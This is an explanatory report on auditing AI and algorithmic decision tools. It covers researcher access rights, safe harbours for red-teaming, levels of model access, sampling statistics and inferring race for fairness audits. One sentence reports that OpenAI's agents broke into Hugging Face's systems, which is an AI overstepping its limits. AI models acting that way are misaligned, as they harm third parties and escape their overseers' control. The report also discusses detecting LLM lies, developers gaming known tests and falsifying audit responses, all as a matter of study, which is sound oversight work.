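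The argument for giving researchers such a right is mostly the same as the argument for Article 40. The delegated act describes researchers' findings as useful for enforcement, and they could be just as useful for enforcing AI rules. Regulators have limited staff and tend to look for problems they already know about. Providers of hiring tools also assess their own products, so a tool could quite possibly reject thousands of people before any outsider examines it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman et al., 2024) adds that AI companies' voluntary access programmes are a poor substitute, because the companies choose who takes part.

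A reasonable objection is that a hiring start-up with 20 employees can't afford a department for data requests, as TikTok can. Lawmakers could address this by limiting the right to large providers, or to systems that public agencies use. The slow start of Article 40 is a bigger worry, since a right to apply helps little if hardly anyone succeeds.

Researchers have already gained a narrow version of the right by accident. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The duties take effect four months later, so vetted researchers should be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT from about December 2026.

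### Why auditees refuse, and the usual answers

Companies and agencies give three main reasons for keeping auditors out. They are often genuine, but each has a standard answer that falls short of refusing altogether:

| Reason | Usual answer | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade secrets:** a competitor could copy the model | Confidentiality terms | Freedom to publish details that others need to check the work |
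| **Privacy:** the records describe real people | Redaction, or analysis in a secure room | Fields that the audit may need, or the ability to share data |
| **Security:** hackers or cheats could exploit what they learn | Vetted researchers and logged access | Time, and the participation of people without an institution behind them |

A secure room can be a physical office or a computer system that researchers log in to. The data stays inside, and researchers normally take out only their results. Under the delegated act, a coordinator that requires such a system must get evidence that each researcher has a personal login, that the operator keeps records of access and that the system has enough computing power for the project. Platforms also can't restrict which analysis software researchers use. This matters because a platform could otherwise technically comply by offering a room where nobody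 can do useful work.

Redaction is a simple way to protect privacy, but it can remove data that an audit needs. Suppose a welfare agency releases its fraud scores after removing names, postcodes and countries of birth. An auditor can no longer test whether the model flags immigrants more often. If the agency instead replaced the names with random codes and let the auditor see the other fields in a secure room, it would protect people nearly as well and the auditor could still run the test.

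Welfare agencies often worry that disclosing how a fraud model works will help people cheat. This is plausible for an input like the number of forms someone files late, but much less so for age or gender, which people can't easily change to get a better score. Age and gender are also usually the inputs a fairness auditor most wants to examine.

### Legal risks for uninvited auditors

Outside auditors often break a platform's terms of service, because most big platforms ban fake accounts and scraping. A platform can close their accounts or sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political ads with data donated by volunteers.

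Researchers in the United States also worried about prison, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors could have argued that breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access. Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper that proposed auditing platforms with fake accounts, challenged the law with several other researchers. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fake job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination.

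In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He then dismissed the case as moot because the researchers no longer faced a risk of prosecution that required a ruling. A year later, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in a case about a police officer who misused a licence-plate database.

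The risk of a civil lawsuit is more serious, as *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In April 2022 an appeals court found that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that November the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment the following month. A court might be more sympathetic to a university, since hiQ was a business and had started the lawsuit itself, but few researchers could afford the litigation.

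The decision against X should help auditors in Europe, because it treats a contractual ban on scraping as a breach of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act when the ban obstructs eligible researchers. But the decision covers only public data on very large platforms, and national computer-misuse laws still apply.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. Many companies offer one to security researchers, inviting them to report flaws and agreeing not to sue. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An audit for racial bias doesn't clearly qualify, because bias isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

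Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to extend this protection to research on bias and other harms. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for testing. The technical commitment matters because a bias or safety test can look exactly like misuse. Someone who sends a chatbot 500 racist prompts may be a racist or may be checking how it responds. The proposal would let an independent party, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance and give suspended researchers a way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting it.

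Progress has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI bias from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account suspensions, which the exemption wouldn't change. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given legal protection to researchers who collect public data from platforms. Senators introduced it in December 2022 and again in June 2023, but Congress passed neither version. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise that its clients can adopt for AI research.

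A company's voluntary promise protects researchers only from that company, which can usually withdraw it for future work. Such a promise gives little protection to someone auditing a hiring tool, because the vendor, the employer and the job site could each object separately. A law could bind all three, but lawmakers would have to define good-faith research narrowly enough that a data broker couldn't claim to be doing it.

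## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

What auditors can find out depends on how much of the system they can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. Their definitions use two technical terms. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned during training, and its *activations* are the intermediate values it calculates on the way from an input to an output. For the CV-scoring tool described earlier, the four kinds would work roughly like this:

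| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit CVs and see the results | Does a two-year career gap lower the score? | Why does it? |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as probabilities or some activations | Was a rejection a near miss or a firm no? | How did the whole model arrive at it? |
| White-box | Sees all weights and activations, and can retrain the model | Does the model work out an applicant's sex from other details? | Why did the developers build it this way? |
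| Outside-the-box | Sees documents, source code, training data, deployment records and internal test results | What did the developers train the tool to predict, and which faults did they know about? | How does the finished tool score a CV that nobody has tried? |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats outside-the-box access as separate because an auditor can read a company's documents without running the model. It also notes that outsiders who examine the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access.

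*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI incidents, uses the terms differently. There, grey-box access means having the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system but not the model's internals. An employer that rents a CV tool might have this kind of access, most of which Casper and colleagues would class as outside-the-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw, not just label the access white-, grey- or black-box.

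### The case that black-box access is insufficient

An auditor with black-box access to a CV tool has to guess which CVs to try from an almost endless variety. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes rare failures easy to miss. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the score most, and keep making such changes until the tool fails. This works very well on image models but is harder on language models, where some of the most effective attacks are still prompts that people write by hand.

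Black-box access also prevents the auditor from seeing what each part of a system does. If a CV tool combines a language model with a filter that rejects anyone without a degree, the auditor sees only the final result and may blame the wrong part. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the tool to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often differs from how the model produced the answer.

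White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from sample outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could read thousands of conversations and still miss the flattery. But if nothing in the model's activations distinguished users who said they were liberal from those who said they were conservative, the chatbot could hardly be treating them differently. Finding a difference in the activations wouldn't prove flattery, since a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers. The researchers also acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

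Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace a fault to its source and decide what to test. For example, researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

To keep models from leaking, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, an arrangement similar to the secure rooms for platform data. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the company to run on the real one. Existing systems for this are fairly limited, and the paper describes designing better ones as an open research problem.

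The argument is convincing for rare or hidden faults, but weaker for a question like "what share of women does this tool reject?", because an auditor can answer that more directly by examining the tool's outputs than by inspecting its weights.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask instead what an auditor needs at a minimum. They divide the evidence by the stage of development it comes from:

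- **Training data** can show that a company was careless, for instance if hardly any of its example CVs came from women. It can't prove that the finished tool is biased, because developers can train very different models on the same data.
- **The training procedure** shows what the developers aimed for. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. An auditor who saw this might have asked Facebook to justify it.
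- **The model's skeleton**, meaning its structure without the weights, shows what goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect. When Twitter published its skeleton, outsiders learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow.
- **The trained model** shows how the actual system behaves.

Only black-box access lets an auditor determine whether a particular tool meets a given standard, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should get at least that. In an earlier article in *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. The same test also works on many different tools, and still works after a developer changes the model's design.

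This is closer to the view of Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outputs don't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and that some audits need more than black-box access. But they doubt that audits under Local Law 144 do, because the law requires only rates. Their claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to real behaviour is too strong, because a company could send false answers, and they themselves list manipulation as an open problem.

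### How many people an audit needs

Even perfect access can't make up for a small sample. If a tool selects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another, and the auditor has data on *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the measured gap is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ].

The standard error is roughly how far a measured gap tends to be from the true one by chance. With selection rates of 50% and 40% and 50 people in each group, it is √(0.25/50 + 0.24/50) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 percentage points, which is about as large as the gap. Quadrupling the size of both groups halves the standard error, and with 1,000 people in each group it is about 2.2 percentage points.

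| People in each group | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured gap of 10 points | Chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points | −9 to 29 points | 17% |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.3 to 20 points | 52% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 3 to 17 points | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6 to 14 points | over 99% |

"Detecting" here means the interval excludes zero. An auditor with 50 people in each group would miss a real 10-point gap about five times out of six.

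Cen and Alur point out that if an audit presumes a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, an employer has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. If the employer instead has to show that the gap between groups is below some limit, say 15 points, it has a reason to hand over more. With a measured gap of 10 points and 50 people in each group, the confidence interval extends to 29 points, so the employer fails. With 1,000 people in each group, it extends only to 14 points, so the employer passes.

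New York's rules for Local Law 144 call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify what the auditor is trying to prove. The rule makes little sense if it requires a statistically significant gap between groups, because a perfectly fair tool would produce one only by chance, however much data the employer supplied.

### Small and intersecting groups

Adding data on a large group barely improves the precision of a comparison with a small one. Suppose an auditor has data on 1,000 men and 50 women, with the same selection rates as before. The margin of error for the difference in rates, which is half the width of the 95% interval, is 13.9 percentage points. With a million men it would still be 13.6, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 women.

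Combining characteristics quickly makes groups small. An employer with 2,000 applicants might divide them by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands. That makes 40 groups averaging 50 people each, and some would have far fewer. If the auditor tests each group at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look unfairly treated even if the tool treats everyone alike.

Audits of error rates need even more data. To find out how often a medical tool misses a disease, an auditor can use only the results for patients who have it. If 5% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the estimate is based on 50 people.

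Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for an audit to find a statistically significant difference in rejection rates. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least nine people in a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. Many hiring tools reject most applicants, and one that rejects 90% could turn down everyone in a group of 30 without failing the test.

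The usual alternative, flagging any gap above a fixed limit, has the opposite fault. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, a 10-point limit would have flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, so the result depended on which people were in the sample. They recommend using a formula like the one above only when each side of the comparison has at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected, and a different method for smaller groups. Fifty people are too few to meet that condition, so the table's figures for groups of that size are rough.

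*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes reporting the "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If the measured gap is 10 points, the significant excess would be about 6 points with 1,000 people in each group and zero with 50. This avoids false alarms, but readers could easily take the zero to mean the tool is fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, warn that a clean result can also mean that the group was too small or that the auditor tested the wrong features.

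An auditor with black-box access can get around part of the problem by writing test CVs and submitting as many as they like. A thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name would show quite precisely how the tool responds to names. They wouldn't show the selection gap among real applicants, whose CVs differ in many other ways. To measure that gap, the auditor could combine data from several years, or from several employers that use the same tool, provided the tool didn't change.

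### Varying access, data and computing power together

Most of the debate has been about access alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a paper from November 2026, tested how far data and computing power can replace it. (Cen also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Alur.) The method has four steps:

1. Train a large number of small models for which the researchers can find the right answer.
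2. Train a second neural network, called a *probe*, to act as the auditor. It receives some queries and the model's responses, and estimates the answer.
3. Vary three things in every combination: how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how large it is. The probe's size stands for the auditor's computing power.
4. Test the probe on models it has never seen, and look for combinations that do equally well.

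If many queries with little access work as well as a few queries with full access, an auditor could accept either.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of a classifier, a model that sorts people into yes and no. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on made-up data with five features, one of which was the person's group. To produce a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for having a gap and penalised others for it. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes or no output. Higher levels added the raw score and then the activations of the three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

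| What the auditor gets more of | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Queries, with medium or large probes | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |

More data or computing power could make a big difference, since an error of 0.10 is 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the model helped only slightly. The sampling arithmetic would suggest this result, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and looking at the hidden layers doesn't add people to the sample.

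The result for computing power is harder to apply. A human auditor can subtract one selection rate from another on paper, but the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had so many inputs that each layer had room for only one or two artificial neurons. Some of the benefit of computing power therefore comes from the design of the experiment. The probe also had the unusual advantage of training on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps. The charts behind these figures show the best of 64 runs for each combination, whereas a real auditor usually gets one attempt.

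In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For a CV tool, this would mean returning another applicant's result. The researchers chose substitutes with the opposite prediction but similar confidence, to make them hard to spot. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the probe was given only predictions, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting score of about 0.69 is clearly better than guessing but not good enough to accuse a company of cheating. The study also assumed that the developer sent the true activations for the substituted input. A developer who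 faked those too would probably be harder to catch.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the probe's score by 0.13 on average, while access to deeper layers added little. With full access and the most data, the probe averaged 0.99 on the type of lie it was trained on but only 0.67 on new types.

### What this means for audit rules

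The new study's fairness result doesn't justify sharing nothing but outputs, though a company could cite it as a reason to do so. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying the EU on the AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example.

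The fairness task measured the size of a gap but not its cause or direction, so even a perfect answer wouldn't show which group did worse or why. Suppose two CV tools each select 50% of men and 40% of women. One gives points for a licence that the job legally requires, and the other deducts points for time spent raising children. They have the same gap, but they need different remedies, and an employer could defend the first tool in court much more easily.

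An auditor with black-box access can learn some of what they need by changing one detail of the input at a time, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model. But they can't tell from outputs alone what the developers trained a tool to predict, which was the source of the bias in the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Finding that out takes outside-the-box access, which Goyal and colleagues didn't test. Their experiments used only the model's outputs and activations, though they suggest that others could extend the method to documents, logs and training data.

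The use of synthetic data with five features matters far less for measuring an overall gap than for finding out where a tool goes wrong. The standard error of the gap depends on the selection rates and the number of people, not on how complicated the model is. When looking for errors, however, a hundred queries can explore a good part of what a five-feature classifier does, but only a tiny fraction of what a tool that reads whole CVs might do.

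The fairness task was also based on the assumption that every response was genuine, and the manipulation task shows how risky that assumption is. More data is a poor substitute for access if the audited company supplies the data and might alter it, although an auditor can catch some false answers by comparing them with records from the system in use.

Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, which seems sensible. The rules should also specify time and scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, but they lacked black-box access to the main model involved, meaning they couldn't query it.

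The most useful change to a law like New York's would be to replace "statistically significant" with a required precision. An auditor needs about 750 people in each group to measure a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% to within 5 percentage points. Many employers will never have that many applicants from a small minority. For those groups, the law could require test CVs and access to the tool's design documents, so the auditor can at least look for features likely to disadvantage these applicants.

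## Data on race, sex and other protected characteristics

To compare how a tool treats Black and white applicants, an auditor has to know each applicant's race. Many organisations don't have this information. Some never asked for it, some aren't allowed to ask, and others would rather not have it because a measured gap can become evidence in a lawsuit.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally stops them from asking about race, except for mortgages, where another law requires them to ask. Credit card and car loan companies therefore have to show that they treat races equally without knowing most customers' race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Lenders may, however, invite applicants to volunteer the information for compliance checks.

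Lenders now also have less reason to look for disparities. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate-impact analysis under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

### Four ways to get the data

| Method | What it needs | What the auditor gets | How it fails |
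|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A question on a form | Each person's own answer | People skip the question |
| Linkage to official records | Names and addresses or birth dates, plus a register that lists the characteristic | The category on record | Many people don't match |
| Trusted third party | An outside body that holds the characteristics, and results from the auditee | Rates for each group | It needs funding and public trust, and its own data may have gaps |
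| Inference | Names, addresses and census statistics | A probability for each group | Some of the guesses are wrong |

Researchers usually judge the other methods against self-report, at least for race. Linkage can work well where a good register exists, but few registers record race. North Carolina's voter file is an exception. When McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) linked it to a commercial voter file for *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, 22.1% of the records either had no race or didn't match. An auditor who linked job applicants to the same file would also lose everyone who isn't registered to vote, including all non-citizens.

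An employer could send a list of applicant codes and results to a trusted third party that had asked the applicants for their race under the same codes. The third party would calculate the selection rates and return only those, so the employer would never learn any individual's race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, think such arrangements are often more reliable than inferring race. But the third party usually has to get its data through self-report or linkage, and people can skip its questions too.

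### Guessing race from names and addresses

The usual method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census statistics: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and where people of each race live. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ],

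where the sum in the denominator covers all the races.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two races, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each race gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white. The probability that this person is Black is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.00012 / 0.00018, or 67%.

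The auditor can use this number in two ways. *Thresholding* means labelling the person Black because the probability is above a cut-off, such as 50%. *Weighting* means counting the person as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, a person's surname is unrelated to where that person lives. This is often untrue, since relatives tend to share a surname and live near each other. McCartan and colleagues add that "Asian" covers groups with very different surnames and home regions. Even so, the method picked the right race for 76% to 80% of voters in their North Carolina data, depending on how precisely they knew the addresses.

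The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surnames and addresses, in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally. Ally had to pay $98 million, and Republican congressional staff later called the analysis "junk science". Meta adopted a version of BISG after a 2022 settlement over housing ads. Insurance regulators in New York and Colorado have considered similar methods, Colorado's in draft rules.

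### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the auditor mislabels a share *e* of each group at random. If the true selection rates are *a* and *b*, the people labelled as the first group are a mixture, with a selection rate of (1 − e)a + eb. For the second group, the rate is (1 − e)b + ea. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

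If two groups have true selection rates of 50% and 40%, and 15% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other, the measured rates are 48.5% and 41.5%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 7. A larger sample doesn't help, because the errors narrow the gap at any sample size. They can also change the audit's result. True rates of 50% and 38% give an impact ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths benchmark, but with the same errors the measured ratio would be 0.83.

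If errors were random, an auditor who knew the error rate, e, could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (1 − 2e). But BISG's errors depend on where people live, which is also related to income, credit and jobs.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lender. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the lender approves all of them. In a poor neighbourhood the numbers are reversed, and the lender rejects everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood gets 30% of the labels wrong. The formula for random errors predicts a measured gap of 16 points, but the auditor finds 100, because everyone labelled "advantaged" got a loan and nobody else did.

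Weighting would give exactly 40 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender favoured the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, weighting would understate the gap, since it gives neighbours the same probabilities whatever their race. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the neighbourhood because they had no surnames. They found that thresholding overstated racial gaps and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off for thresholding from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse.

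McCartan and colleagues tested full BISG on a million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew. By self-reported race, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. Assigning each voter their most probable race (thresholding) gave an estimate of 32.5 points, and weighting voters by their race probabilities gave 24.1. The test used party registration rather than hiring decisions, but it shows how far off an estimate can be even when most of the labels are right.

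The paper's own correction gave 48.5 points. It assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That may be reasonable for tax data, which the paper also analyses, but not for a CV tool that might penalise certain names, which a hiring audit should check.

Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions in a single dataset. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to car insurance prices and compared each group's average monthly premium with that of white voters. Their version of BISG also used first names.

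| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race, if errors were unrelated to premiums | Inferred race, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferring race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated the other two gaps. The overstatement probably arose because the method tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and premiums in those areas are higher. The effect may be unusually strong here because the researchers gave everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode the same premium, the average quote for a standard driver.

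Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, meaning that 73.9% of the people their method labelled Black were Black. Their table shows that the method labelled 32% of all Black voters as white, an error that the accuracy figure does not count.

A more accurate method of inferring race can still misestimate the gap between racial groups if its remaining errors are related to the outcome. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion. An auditor who has to infer race could ask a random sample of applicants for their race and compare the inferred gap with the real one. Without this check, reporting a range of possible gaps is more honest than reporting a single figure.

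### People with no label

In the Barcelona hiring data, 24.0% of entries had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin, according to Galdón-Clavell. If people leave these fields blank at random, the estimated gap is less precise but still right on average. The audit can be badly wrong if the blanks are related to how the system treats people.

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs, and 24% of each group don't state their gender:

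| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated | 380 of 3,800 (10%) | 380 of 3,800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Gender not stated | 180 of 1,200 (15%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 560 of 5,000 (11.2%) | 440 of 5,000 (8.8%) | 0.79 |

An auditor who excludes people with blank demographic fields will report equal selection rates, although the true ratio is below four-fifths. The auditor can't detect the error from the overall selection rate of the excluded people, because it is also 10%.

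Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for audits under Local Law 144 forbid auditors to use inferred race or sex, so anyone who didn't report theirs drops out of the ratios. The ban is defensible, given how badly inference can go wrong. The audit criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for the same law would allow inference if the company explains and justifies its method. The city requires each audit to publish the number of people it left out. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures, including such counts, none of which requires an institution to collect new data. Publishing how many of the excluded people the tool selected would also help, because readers could then work out the best and worst possible ratios.

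People who do answer can still drop out of the ratios under the city's 2% exception for small groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish this exception. By their figures, multiracial people make up about 3% of New Yorkers, enough to stay in a comparison by race. When the auditor also splits them by sex, each group falls below 2%, so an audit could omit both multiracial women and men.

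### EU rules on using sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, with ten exceptions. The categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs one of the exceptions to compare people by ethnicity. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the dilemma this creates for developers, who are legally expected to check for discrimination based on data they are generally forbidden to collect.

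Inferring ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can also fall under the prohibition.

The original AI Act made room for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union replaced that provision with a new Article 4a in July 2026. It also covers employers and other deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. One of the reasons given is that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

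- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including replacing names with codes.
- It lets in only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality, and documents their access.
- It doesn't transmit the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
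- It records why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have worked.

The words "strictly necessary" were disputed. EU data protection bodies urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that standard, according to the National Law Review, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored it. For deployers, and for systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require it. An employer can therefore choose not to check whether its CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, at least under this article.

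The ban on access by other parties is a problem for independent audits. A company could argue that an auditor it hires works on its behalf and isn't an "other party", but the text doesn't settle this. The argument seems even harder to make for a trusted third party that holds the data. This exception doesn't cover university researchers unless they provide or deploy the system themselves, so they would need another one, such as the GDPR's for scientific research. A hired auditor could send the company a program to run on the data and receive only the group totals, but would then have to trust that the company ran it properly.

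The deletion rule protects people, but once the data is gone, nobody can recheck the audit against the original records.

### The case against collecting the data

Some people have good reasons for not wanting anyone to hold this data. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population records that listed religion to find Jews. The everyday risk is that someone uses the data to discriminate, for example through the unrecorded sex and age filters on Barcelona's hiring platform. Galdón-Clavell suggests that fear of discrimination may be one reason so few candidates registered as non-binary.

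The usual safeguard is to make questions about protected characteristics voluntary and keep the answers away from anyone who makes decisions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU's conditions into practical checks, such as whether a log records every access and whether the company has a written procedure for deletion. Auditors should also avoid publishing rates for tiny groups. If a report states that an employer rejected both of its non-binary applicants, the applicants' colleagues may be able to identify them.

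These measures work better against a prejudiced recruiter than against a hostile government, which could order a company to hand the data over. Only deleting the data before such an order arrives gives much protection against that. But refusing to collect the data doesn't prevent people's race or ethnicity from being inferred. Employers already have applicants' names and addresses, which are enough for BISG to estimate both, and a biased tool can use the same information.

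For most hiring audits, asking a voluntary question about protected characteristics and storing the answers separately seems worth the risk. Where a leak could expose people to arrest or violence, the auditor can instead use invented CVs, which don't record any real person's characteristics.

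## Checking that the evidence matches the system in use

An auditor can have complete data on race and sex and still test the wrong system. The vendor of a CV tool might send the auditor the January version although employers have been using the March one, or an employer might leave a month out of its records. The auditor therefore has to check that the model, data and logs match the system used on applicants.

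Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a filter rejects 100 men and 300 women before the tool scores anyone. The tool then selects half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women, or 450 men and 350 women. If the employer's export lists only the people the tool scored, the impact ratio is 1. If it lists all applicants, the selection rates are 45% for men and 35% for women, and the ratio is 0.78.

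This could easily be an honest mistake, since the person who made the export may not have known about the filter. But a company can also mislead an auditor on purpose, by picking favourable records or giving different answers from the ones its customers get. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare this to the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during tests. An auditor often can't tell a mistake from deception by looking at the data, but the same checks can catch both.

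### Facebook's missing users

Through a research consortium called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics data on how people viewed, clicked on and shared links. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that the US data included only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with enough political pages to make their leanings clear. Researchers had been using the data for about two years by then.

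Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the research data with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts. A mismatch alone doesn't show which source is wrong, but Facebook admitted that the error was in the research data. According to Engadget, it blamed a "technical error" and said the data for other countries was accurate. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk.

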